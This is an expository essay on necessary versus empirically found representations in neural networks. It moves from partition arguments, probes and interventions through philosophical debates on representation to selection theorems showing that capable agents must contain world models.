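# What neural networks must represent and what trained networks are found to represent

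## Two kinds of claim about what a network represents

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Along the way it computes long lists of numbers that no programmer labelled, and researchers make two kinds of claim about what those numbers represent.

Some claims cover every network that can do a given job. For example, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals "must have learned a predictive model of its environment". They assumed nothing about the agent's design or training. Other claims report what researchers found when they examined particular trained networks. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus inspected the image classifier AlexNet and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded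 to increasingly complex patterns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place that study near the start of modern interpretability research, which tries to work out what networks learn and why they behave as they do.

The AlexNet finding doesn't rule out an equally good classifier with no edge detectors, and the theorem about agents doesn't show where in a particular agent to look for the model. Yet people often use the same verb, "represents", for both results, so it takes some care to tell them apart.

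### Networks, hidden states and training

Each layer of a simple network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed non-linear step to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the output. A hidden state, written h, or h(x) for the input x, is the list of numbers at some point between the network's input and its final output. In the broad sense common in machine learning, a representation is how h varies with x.

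Designers choose the architecture (how many layers, how wide, what connects to what), a set of examples and a measure of error. The weights start at random values, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples. So designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez and colleagues put it. Two runs from different random starts end with different weights but often perform about the same.

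### What the task alone requires

Suppose a network's output depends on the input x only through the hidden state h(x). Then the output is g(h(x)), where g is the function the rest of the network computes. If two inputs produce the same hidden state, g returns the same output for both. So if two inputs get different outputs, their hidden states must differ.

A partition sorts a set of inputs into groups so that each input belongs to exactly one group. The hidden state defines a partition by grouping inputs that share a value of h, and the output defines one in the same way. The argument shows that the hidden state's partition is at least as fine as the output's, meaning that it may split an output group but never merge two of them. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a closely related result for agents that act on a memory of what they have observed. If the memory does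 not distinguish two histories that require opposite bets, the agent must do badly on at least one of them. Nayebi also bounds how much of this merging can occur in an agent that mostly succeeds.

Little about the condition is specific to neural networks. It also holds when one clerk reads a form and passes a slip of paper to a second clerk, who stamps "accept" or "reject". Forms that need different stamps must get different slips. But if the second clerk can also see the form, the slip can be blank. Similarly, if a network's input reaches the output by a second route, h can be constant and the argument fails.

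This matters in practice because information can take many routes through a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for each position in the text at each layer, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. Information can therefore reach the output without passing through the state at any one position in a middle layer. The condition does apply to the states at all positions taken together, though at first these are little more than a copy of the text and satisfy it trivially. It also applies to the final state at the last position, from which the model computes its prediction of the next word.

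A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a single state forward, is a much cleaner case. As *L²M* (2025) describes, earlier items affect later outputs through that one state in a recurrent network, whereas a transformer stores numbers for every earlier position, so its store grows with the text. The same task can therefore require the two designs to hold different things in any one place. To decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a recurrent network reading from left to right must carry the running parity (odd or even so far), because two beginnings of opposite parity require opposite answers when the same bits follow. A transformer need not hold a running parity anywhere. As *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes, it can compute the parity of pairs in one layer, combine pairs into fours in the next, and finish a string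 of length n in log₂ n layers.

### An example with nine inputs

Take a network that receives two numbers a and b, each 0, 1 or 2, and returns the remainder when a + b is divided by 3. It has nine possible inputs and three possible outputs.

| Output | Inputs (a, b) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), (1,2), (2,1) |
| 1 | (0,1), (1,0), (2,2) |
| 2 | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) |

A hidden state through which everything passes must take different values for inputs in different rows, so it needs at least three values. It may keep or drop any distinction between inputs in the same row. There are five ways to group the three inputs in a row: all together, all apart, or any one of them set apart from the other two. The rows are independent, so 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 partitions satisfy the condition. Nine inputs have 21,147 partitions, so the task rules out more than 99 per cent of them.

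This result is weaker than it sounds, because the task allows very different hidden representations. One of the 125 has just three hidden values, so the network has already computed the answer by the time it reaches h. Another has nine, and there h may be just a copy of the input, with all the computation still to come.

The condition also doesn't determine the geometry. The three values could be the numbers 0, 1 and 2, or the corners of a triangle, or 5, −40 and 1,000. If the network has six layers in a single chain, the condition holds at each of them, and the network could compute the sum in the first layer or the last. The condition also doesn't determine which of the numbers in h the later layers use. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much hidden representations can vary in two-layer networks with no non-linear step. The weights leading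 into the hidden layer need only preserve enough information for the readout to solve the task. In one of their examples, the hidden states for a set of items trace the shape of an elephant, and the network still performs its task as well as any such network can.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

"The network needs at least three hidden values" applies to every network that does the task, given the single route through h. It is a necessary constraint, proved from stated conditions. Examining trained networks cannot establish such a claim, though a single counterexample would refute it.

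People who study a single network often mean instead that this network stops working without a certain part. They usually test this by ablation, which removes a component (by setting its output to zero, say) and checks how the behaviour changes. The result applies only to that network, since another might do the same job without such a part. Even for that network, the test can mislead. In one well-studied task, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one name, and the language model has to supply the other. In the intact model, three attention heads, small units that move information between positions, do most of the copying of the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over its rival by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Ablation therefore makes the three heads look nearly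 dispensable, even though the intact model relies on them.

A feature can also seem necessary in a looser sense, because it has appeared in every training run so far. Barez and colleagues list among their field's unproven assumptions the hypothesis that models trained separately on similar tasks tend to arrive at similar internal representations or algorithms. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) tests a more specific version of this hypothesis, that two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. Such a regularity is an empirical constraint, and its strength depends on the number and variety of the runs. If 20 independent runs show no exception, exceptions could still make up as many as one run in seven or so, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That figure covers only runs set up in the same way, not runs with a different optimiser,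 a wider network or other data.

### Present, easily read, used

The word "represents" is also ambiguous in a parallel way. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels: a state carries information, a state carries it in a usable form, or the system uses the state. In their standard example, the signals leaving the retina contain the information that a cat is in view, but in a tangled form that takes much further processing to read. Similarly, an encrypted file contains information that a reader without the key cannot use.

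The usual tool for the middle level is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's hidden states without changing the network. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers in h. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests whether information is linearly readable, which is a narrower question than whether it is present at all. A powerful enough probe, however, may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in h.

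The nine inputs illustrate the gap. Let h be the pair (a, b). The answer is present in h because the pair determines it, but no linear probe can sort the nine inputs by their answer. The three inputs in each row of the table average to the point (1, 1), so any weighted sum of a and b has the same average over every row. It therefore can't be higher for all of one row than for all of another. A code with a separate on/off unit for each value of a and each value of b doesn't help, for the same reason.

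Suppose instead that h has two parts, one holding the answer and the other holding a copy of a, and that the later layers read only the answer. A probe would recover a perfectly, even though the network never uses that copy. Finding this out requires an intervention, which means changing a hidden state partway through the computation and observing how the output changes. Two kinds of intervention are ablation and patching, which swaps in a hidden state recorded from a different input. Here, overwriting the copy of a would not change the answer, but overwriting the other part would.

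In real networks too, the information a probe can decode from a layer may differ from the information that affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe can recover the count with high accuracy from the states at the objects' positions, yet patching those states no longer affects the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the states at the same positions flips the prediction, though probes recover little about the count. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general rule with a language model that refuses harmful requests. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be read from a layer, and a successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal on the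 prompts tested. Neither result is enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism.

Some philosophers would keep the word "representation" for states that the system uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman also reports the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine learning counts almost any causal step between input and output as a representation. The complaint seems fair, but the broad usage is too well established to change. One can still say each time whether the information is present, easily read or used. The theorem about agents is a claim about presence. Richens and colleagues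 state that they prove a world model is encoded in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent plans with it.

### What a claim can rest on

Every claim that a network must contain something depends on a condition, stated or not. The condition may concern the task, the architecture and its size, optimality under some added penalty, the training procedure, or one particular model. Conditions later in this list determine more about the inside of the network but apply to fewer networks.

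If we know only the task and assume that everything passes through h, 125 partitions remain in the example. Theorems that start from competence mostly rely on this same information, so they have the same limits. As Nayebi remarks, no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

Architecture and size reduce the number of possible partitions. If h consists of two units that can each be only on or off, it has at most four values, and only ten of the 125 partitions fit. Architecture can also require that information be readable from h, not merely present in it. If the last step of the network takes weighted sums of h and picks the highest, the answer must be linearly readable from that h, because that is how the network computes it.

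Requiring a network to minimise some quantity, as well as get the answers right, can completely determine which partition it represents. Among all the networks that get the nine answers right, those with the fewest distinct hidden values share a single partition, the one in the table. Nayebi's general result of this form is that successful agents whose memories keep no unneeded distinctions must agree on the partition, up to relabelling. Such a requirement can also determine the geometry of the hidden states. Braun and colleagues compare four classes of best-fitting solution for their linear networks by the representational similarity matrix, which records how alike the hidden states are for each pair of inputs. This matrix is close to arbitrary if the solution only has to fit as well as possible, or if it must also have the smallest overall map from input to output. The matrix is unique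 if the solution minimises the size of the hidden states together with the readout weights, or the size of all the weights, and the hidden states themselves are then determined up to rotation and reflection. These results hold whatever algorithm found the solution. But a network can get the answers right without minimising any of these quantities, so anyone who applies the results to a real network has to show that something in its training pushed it towards a solution that does.

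If we trained a hundred networks on the nine inputs and found the three-value partition in ninety of them, the task couldn't explain the result, because all 125 partitions fit the data perfectly. The explanation would be inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It may come from the architecture, the random starting weights, the optimiser or an explicit penalty on large weights. (The order of the list is a little loose here, since training may lean towards an efficient solution without ever reaching the most efficient one.) A claim about inductive bias concerns what training tends to produce, so a different optimiser could make it false even if the task stayed the same.

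The single trained model is at the far end. Researchers can inspect its every weight and, in principle, settle any question about h, but even an exact answer may reveal little about the task. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease: researchers should not treat the model's circuits as a definitive account of the disease until those circuits have reappeared across several random starts.

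## Philosophical arguments about what must be represented

Some claims about what a system must represent rest on an analysis of the task rather than a theorem or an examination of a network. Philosophers and roboticists disputed such claims well before large neural networks existed. Each argument starts with something a system can do, such as holding a steady speed or understanding a sentence, and draws a conclusion about what any system that does it must contain.

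### Robots and a steam engine

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *Intelligence without representation*. Most AI programs of the time built a central model of the world from sensor readings, planned with the model, and then acted. Brooks's robots had no central model and instead ran layers of simple control circuits, each linking sensing to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The robots got around real offices with people walking about. Brooks concluded that getting around doesn't require a central model and, more ambitiously, that designers could build most of intelligence without one.

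The working robots are a counterexample, which establishes the claim about getting around, but the result is narrow. A sonar reading that makes the robot turn away still carries information about an obstacle, and the circuits use that information. Brooks seems to have accepted this. A later historical survey with the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his remark that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. The claim about most of intelligence extrapolates from simple cases. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed that creatures can do a startling amount without reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what they can do without concepts.

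In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder offered a counterexample: James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. A computer program for the same job might repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor has no such sequence of steps. Van Gelder concluded that it regulates the engine without representing anything, and that cognition might work in a similar way.

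Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. On this account, a representation involves a thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on the state because of that information. Here, the arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism acts on it. Watt needed the arms because the flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly and the arm angle can. Bechtel also answered van Gelder's four arguments against this reading.

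| Argument that the arms do not represent speed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. | They describe arms that rise with the speed and so close the valve. That is standing in for the speed, whatever word one uses. |
| A correlation between angle and speed is not enough. | True, but the valve mechanism also uses the angle, and Watt designed it to. |
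| There isn't even a correlation, because the arms lag behind the speed except at equilibrium. | A representation can be late, or partly wrong, and still represent. |
| Angle and speed continuously determine each other, which is too subtle a relationship for the concept. | One thing can stand in for another and also affect it. |

If the engine holds a steady speed ω, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). Here g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms and n is the gearing between engine and spindle. Each steady speed fast enough to lift the arms therefore has its own angle. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, so the angle also depends on the recent past, and the same angle can occur at two different speeds.

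Both philosophers accept all of this, so they don't disagree about the mechanism. The psychologist François Tonneau suggests that they probably have different conceptions of representation, which seems right. The angle carries information about the speed that is easily read and used, and further measurement would not persuade someone who thinks representation requires more than that. What the governor needs also doesn't depend on who is right about the word "representation". The valve gets its information about the speed only through the arms, so when the lag gives two speeds the same angle, the valve gets the same setting for both, regardless of which setting each needed.

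The Watt governor shows at most that some regulation is possible without representations, not that minds lack them. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) therefore defends the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis.

### Things that are absent or abstract

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without representing?* (1994), accepted the examples of the robots and the governor but thought them too easy, because in each case the surroundings supply a signal that can steer behaviour from moment to moment. Other problems are "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are absent, or abstract in the sense that no common physical signal marks them out. One of their examples is that macaques avoid fights with an animal they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, long after the grooming is over. Facchin's *Defusing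 the representation-hungry challenge* gives the pope's belongings as an abstract case, since a ring and a robe look nothing alike.

The argument about absent things starts from the fact that the monkey's behaviour depends on a past event. Nothing in its present surroundings carries information about that event, so something in the monkey does. This is close to a proof, and the same argument applied to the clerk's slip of paper, with the slip in place of the monkey's internal state.

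Facchin objects to the premise about surroundings, arguing that the information usually is available in the environment. For example, a shopper with a list doesn't have to remember what to buy. The objection succeeds wherever the environment does supply the information, which one has to check case by case. Facchin also points out that Clark and Toribio didn't rule out an explanation without representations. They thought only that nobody had supplied one for these problems.

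The proof also doesn't establish representation in a demanding sense, because it shows only that there must be a lasting internal difference, and a scar is one too. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) similarly argue that thinking about absent and abstract things can't settle the debate, because whether it requires representation depends on whether simpler cognition does.

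There is no such proof for abstract things. A system may have to respond in the same way to the ring and the robe, but it doesn't have to treat them alike before it responds. It could use a long enough list with a separate entry for each object. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds whole conversations this way, by looking up stored replies. A common internal state becomes useful when storage is limited or when the system has to recognise papal objects it has never encountered, but the concept of an abstract thing doesn't imply either condition.

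### Systematic thought and structured symbols

In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued from the way human thoughts hang together.

1. Thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The explanation is that thoughts have parts, and that mental processes act on how the parts fit together, as a logician's rules act on formulas.
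3. Neural networks don't have states with parts of this kind, unless they implement a system of symbols.

They concluded that networks either fail to explain systematic thought or merely provide the hardware for a symbol system.

Paul Smolensky replied that a network's state can have parts without storing them in separate places. His method multiplies a code for each role in a sentence by a code for whatever fills it, then adds the results. Suppose the lover's role is coded as (1, 1), the beloved's role as (1, −1), John as 3 and Mary as 1. Then "John loves Mary" is 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2), and "Mary loves John" is (4, −2). Neither number in a pair represents John or Mary alone, but half the sum of the two numbers always gives the lover, and half the difference gives the beloved. Real versions use long vectors in place of 3 and 1. Bechtel notes that van Gelder, before he wrote about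 the governor, drew on this work to argue that such implicit structure might be enough.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that an engineer can wire up a systematic network, but could equally wire up one that handles "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so the architecture doesn't explain why thinkers are always systematic. That seems correct, but as Kenneth Aizawa later argued at length, it applies to symbols too, because a programmer can write a grammar that allows one sentence and forbids the other.

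Language models have made it much harder to argue that neural networks can't recombine what they learn, but they train on so much text that it is hard to tell recombination from memory. Researchers therefore train transformers on artificial data that leaves out chosen combinations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews the results. Standard transformers handle new combinations of known words and familiar structures almost perfectly. In early tests they failed almost completely on new structures, such as deeper nesting than in their training data, but later work traced much of the failure to quirks in the notation the benchmarks used for meanings. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, and it matched human accuracy on new languages. Critics then showed that it couldn't handle more repetitions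 than its training had included.

In the review's most telling result, a transformer learned to trace variables through short programs (if a = 5 and b = a, what is b?). It first used shortcuts tied to particular content and later developed a general procedure that worked for any variables. One architecture therefore supports both kinds of solution, as Fodor and McLaughlin said, and ordinary training led to the systematic one. Systematicity in such a network is an empirical constraint, and explaining it means explaining the training. Millière and Buckner say it is still disputed whether the learned procedure amounts to a symbol system.

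### Conditions of possibility

Immanuel Kant used a more general form of argument, now called a transcendental argument. *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant* (Swanson, 2016) describes it as justifying a claim by showing that some fact of experience would be impossible unless the claim were true. For example, Kant argued that people must take events to have causes, because otherwise they could not tell a sequence of events in the world from a mere sequence of perceptions.

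Transcendental arguments have the form "we have experience; experience is possible only if X is true; therefore X is true". The form is valid, so the difficulty is in establishing the second premise. Barry Stroud objected in *Transcendental Arguments* (1968) that such reasoning establishes less than X. Perhaps nobody could have experience without believing that objects persist unobserved. It doesn't follow that objects do persist unobserved, since the belief alone would be enough to make experience possible. One could close the gap by adding that a statement has meaning only if people can tell whether it is true, but that principle would refute the sceptic by itself and make the transcendental argument unnecessary.

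A similar gap opens when someone argues that an agent must contain a map because nobody can make sense of its behaviour otherwise. That is a fact about the people doing the explaining. (Formal proofs that competence requires a world model avoid the problem by deriving the model from the agent's choices.)

Richard Evans takes Kant to be asking what any physical system must do to achieve experience (*The Apperception Engine*, 2022), and he built a computer program based on Kant's answer. Evans (2020), in *Kant's Cognitive Architecture*, defines making sense of a stream of sensor readings as finding explicit causal rules that explain the readings and meet four conditions of unity. Relations must connect all the objects, constraints must tie the concepts together (a light can't be both on and off), every moment must satisfy the constraints, and causal rules must link each moment to the next.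 The engine searches for such rules. On nursery tunes, number puzzles from IQ tests and scenes where objects pass out of view, it predicted later readings and filled in missing ones, and it significantly outperformed neural networks. Evans attributes this to the unity conditions, which act as a strong inductive bias and let the engine learn from very little data.

These results aren't evidence for Kant's "only if". The engine's theories satisfy the conditions because Evans designed it to accept no others. The experiments suggest that the conditions help a learner with little data, but a learner without them might only need more data. The conditions are necessary for "making sense" only because Evans defined the phrase that way, believing that predicting the next reading isn't enough. Someone who thinks it is enough can reject the definition. Evans also acknowledges having to choose between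 interpretations of Kant, because a program has to implement a specific one.

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi rejects transplanting Kantian structures into AI programs and considers language models as they are. Fazi argues that producing language, whether or not a human does it, always combines representations into unified structures, so a language model builds "a representational world within". If this is right, it holds for every language model whatever its weights, so it can't help predict what a particular hidden state contains.

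### Predicting words and tracking truth

Many arguments about language models start from how they are trained. One is that a model doesn't track truth, because training rewards it only for predicting the next word and people write many false things. An opposite argument is that a model that predicts well must track facts about the world, because those facts help to predict what people write.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that the training task does not settle whether a language model tracks truth. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet tracking truth can help an animal survive and reproduce. Tracking truth might likewise help a model predict text, but whether a given model tracks truth is an empirical question. Millière and Buckner call the sceptical inference from the training task to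 the conclusion that a model does not track truth the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

A model can predict text equally well with different representations. Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of the texts that raise some question give a popular wrong answer, and the rest give the right one. Given the question alone, the best prediction assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, and a model can make that prediction by storing frequencies. It can do better when the earlier text reveals whether the writer is an encyclopaedist or a gossip. Dividing answers into true and false would then help it predict what the encyclopaedist writes on thousands of questions. But dividing them into what encyclopaedias say and what they don't would work equally well, and the two divisions differ only where encyclopaedias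 are wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The probes had probably detected something that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences. This is evidence against the probes, but the model might still track truth in some other way. Later training may also matter. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factual accuracy.

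### Quine and Friedman on the division

Most of these arguments combine a claim about meaning (what counts as representing, or as making sense) with a claim about which mechanisms are possible. Separating what must be so from what researchers have found requires distinguishing these two kinds of claim, and W. V. Quine doubted that anyone can do this sharply. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that philosophers explain "true by meaning alone" through sameness of meaning, and sameness of meaning through notions just as unclear. He also argued that people can test beliefs against experience only in groups. When a prediction fails, they can keep any one belief by changing others, and they can revise any belief, even a law of logic.

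The governor fits Quine's picture well. "The arm angle doesn't represent the speed" could be part of a definition of representation or a discovery about governors, and the dispute doesn't settle which. The three-value result for the network with nine inputs withstands Quine's argument better, because it follows from what a function is. A follower of Quine can say that mathematics is revisable in principle, but no experiment on a network would give anyone a reason to revise this result. If a trained network seemed to violate it, researchers would look for a second route from input to output. Quine's argument applies more strongly to the claim that a particular network meets the result's conditions, which people can always defend or give up by adjusting something else.

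Michael Friedman's *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) accepts that every principle can be revised but argues that principles have different roles. Newton's law of gravity predicts how bodies accelerate. His laws of motion determine what a force is and what counts as acceleration, so the law of gravity couldn't be tested without them. Physicists held the laws of motion fixed while testing the law of gravity, and replaced them when Einstein changed the framework.

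Interpretability has principles with a similar role. To test whether a model stores a noun's grammatical number along a certain direction in its hidden state, a researcher first has to assume that features are directions. The experiment then tests the claim about number, although enough results that fit poorly with the assumption about directions could lead the field to drop it. Even the three-value result assumes a framework in which hidden states have exact values. If noise is added to h, one input can produce many hidden states, and different inputs can sometimes produce the same one. The proof is still valid but no longer describes the network, so instead of counting values, researchers have to ask how often the later layers could tell two inputs apart.

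## Theorems that start from what an agent can do

Arguments about governors and monkeys often get stuck on what "represent" means. Another approach is to define competence numerically and prove what follows from it. In 2021 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth named such results selection theorems, because a process that selects systems for performing well, such as evolution or training, also selects for whatever good performance requires.

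### Two theorems from control

The best-known early example is the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their setting, a regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so its response is a function of the state. They called this function a model of the system.

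But a function can be constant. Suppose closing a shutter keeps a room at 18 degrees whatever the weather. A regulator that always closes the shutter regulates perfectly and satisfies the theorem, even though it ignores the weather. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, which they don't count as meaningful evidence of a model. The objection seems right, and the proof establishes far less than the paper's title suggests.

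Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator has to store its observations in a memory before it learns which of many goals it will have. If the set of goals is rich enough, the memory must preserve how probable each state of the system is, given those observations. The shutter trick no longer works because no single response suits every goal. The theorems of the last few years also rely on a variety of goals.

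In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle, which has a stronger conclusion but needs stronger assumptions. It covers linear control systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the current quantities. If a controller brings an error all the way to zero despite a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the system's parameters change slightly, its feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

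For example, let a car's speed v change at the rate −v + u + d, where u is the push from the engine and d is the effect of a steady slope. If the controller sets u to k times the shortfall from a target speed r, the car settles at a shortfall of (r − d)/(1 + k). A larger k makes the shortfall smaller but doesn't remove it. If u instead grows at a rate proportional to the shortfall, it stops changing only when the shortfall is zero. The controller now contains a quantity, u, that stays constant when it receives no input, as d does. Watt's governor has no such part, because its valve setting depends directly on the angle of its arms, so an engine under a heavier load settles at a slightly lower speed.

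An engineer could calibrate a controller without this part for one slope, but the calibration would fail on another. In the cases the principle covers, the controller contains and uses the copy. However, the copy is of the disturbance, not the car, and the proof requires linearity and an error of exactly zero.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues study an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows its current state and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to each state s′ with a fixed probability P. They don't assume linearity or that the agent performs perfectly. They define a world model as an estimate of all these transition probabilities with limited error.

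A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state s eventually" or "be in state s′ at the next step", or several sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The paper's example is the goal of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 45 per cent of the time.

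The proof uses either-or goals. Each goal specifies a state s, an action a and an outcome s′. The agent has to return to s and take action a 50 times. Its first move commits it to predicting either that s′ will follow at most k times or that s′ will follow more than k times. It succeeds if the prediction comes true. The agent can't influence how often s′ follows, so the best it can do is choose the likelier prediction.

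The number of times s′ follows has a binomial distribution centred near 50P. When k is small, a perfect agent opens with "more than k", and once k passes the middle of the distribution, it switches to "at most k". Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities can therefore estimate P by giving the agent these goals for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and dividing the k at which it switches by 50.

Suppose P is 0.5. The chance of more than 24 occurrences is 0.556, and so is the chance of at most 25. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 25, which gives an estimate of 0.5. An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two predictions are almost equally good. If it chose wrongly at k = 24, it would succeed with probability 0.444 instead of 0.556, a shortfall of 20 per cent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can't fall that far short, so it also switches at 25.

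For any P, any failure rate below 1 and any depth n above 1, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening move uses one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The actual error here is zero. The bound is looser because it must cover every combination of P, n and δ, and because it rests on an inequality that assumes little about the distribution's shape.

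In the formula, greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same error bound at depth 901 as an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, depth 101 and failure rate 0.1 give a bound of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

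The premise is about success in the real environment, unlike the premises of older representation theorems. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, and Richens and colleagues remark that one may be able to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem requires no rationality axioms, and the model it recovers approximates the actual transition probabilities, because an agent without that information would fail at some of the goals.

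They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All of them failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's premise. Even so, when the method used goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method can therefore work when the premise is false, at least in a small world. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, but the agents planned with explicit built-in models, so the experiment isn't evidence that agents without such models acquire them.

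### What goals don't require

Agents with only immediate goals need no world model. Suppose every goal concerns the state right after the agent's first action. The best action is the one most likely to reach the goal state, so the agent has to rank actions but doesn't need to know their probabilities of success. It makes the same choice between two actions whether those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals places no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

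Even a perfect agent with long-term goals may lack some knowledge of its environment. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities are almost always equally compatible with Y affecting X. An agent can pursue new goals in the same environment without knowing which is true, but it needs to know if it must adapt when someone sets X by hand. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

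Nayebi gives a similar limit for counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two devices each have a button, a light and a hidden coin that is flipped afresh each time. On the first device, the light comes on for heads, and the button does nothing. On the second, the light comes on for heads if nobody presses the button and for tails if somebody does. Both lights come on half the time, with or without a press. But if the light comes on when nobody has pressed the button, a press would have made no difference on the first device, while on the second it would have kept the light off. The transition probabilities are identical, so knowing them perfectly doesn't tell an agent which device it has.

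### Bets, regret and memory

The theorem about general agents assumes that the agent is deterministic, sees the full state and is competent at every goal in a given set. Nayebi weakens all three conditions. The agent may randomize its choices, may see only part of the state, and has to do well only on average over a set of tests.

Each test is a bet on whether an event will happen after specified future actions, such as whether the light will be on after two steps to the left. The agent bets for or against the event based on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Let p be the event's probability. The margin m is the distance between p and ½, so the better bet wins with probability ½ + m. Regret is how far the agent's chance of winning falls below ½ + m, as a fraction of ½ + m.

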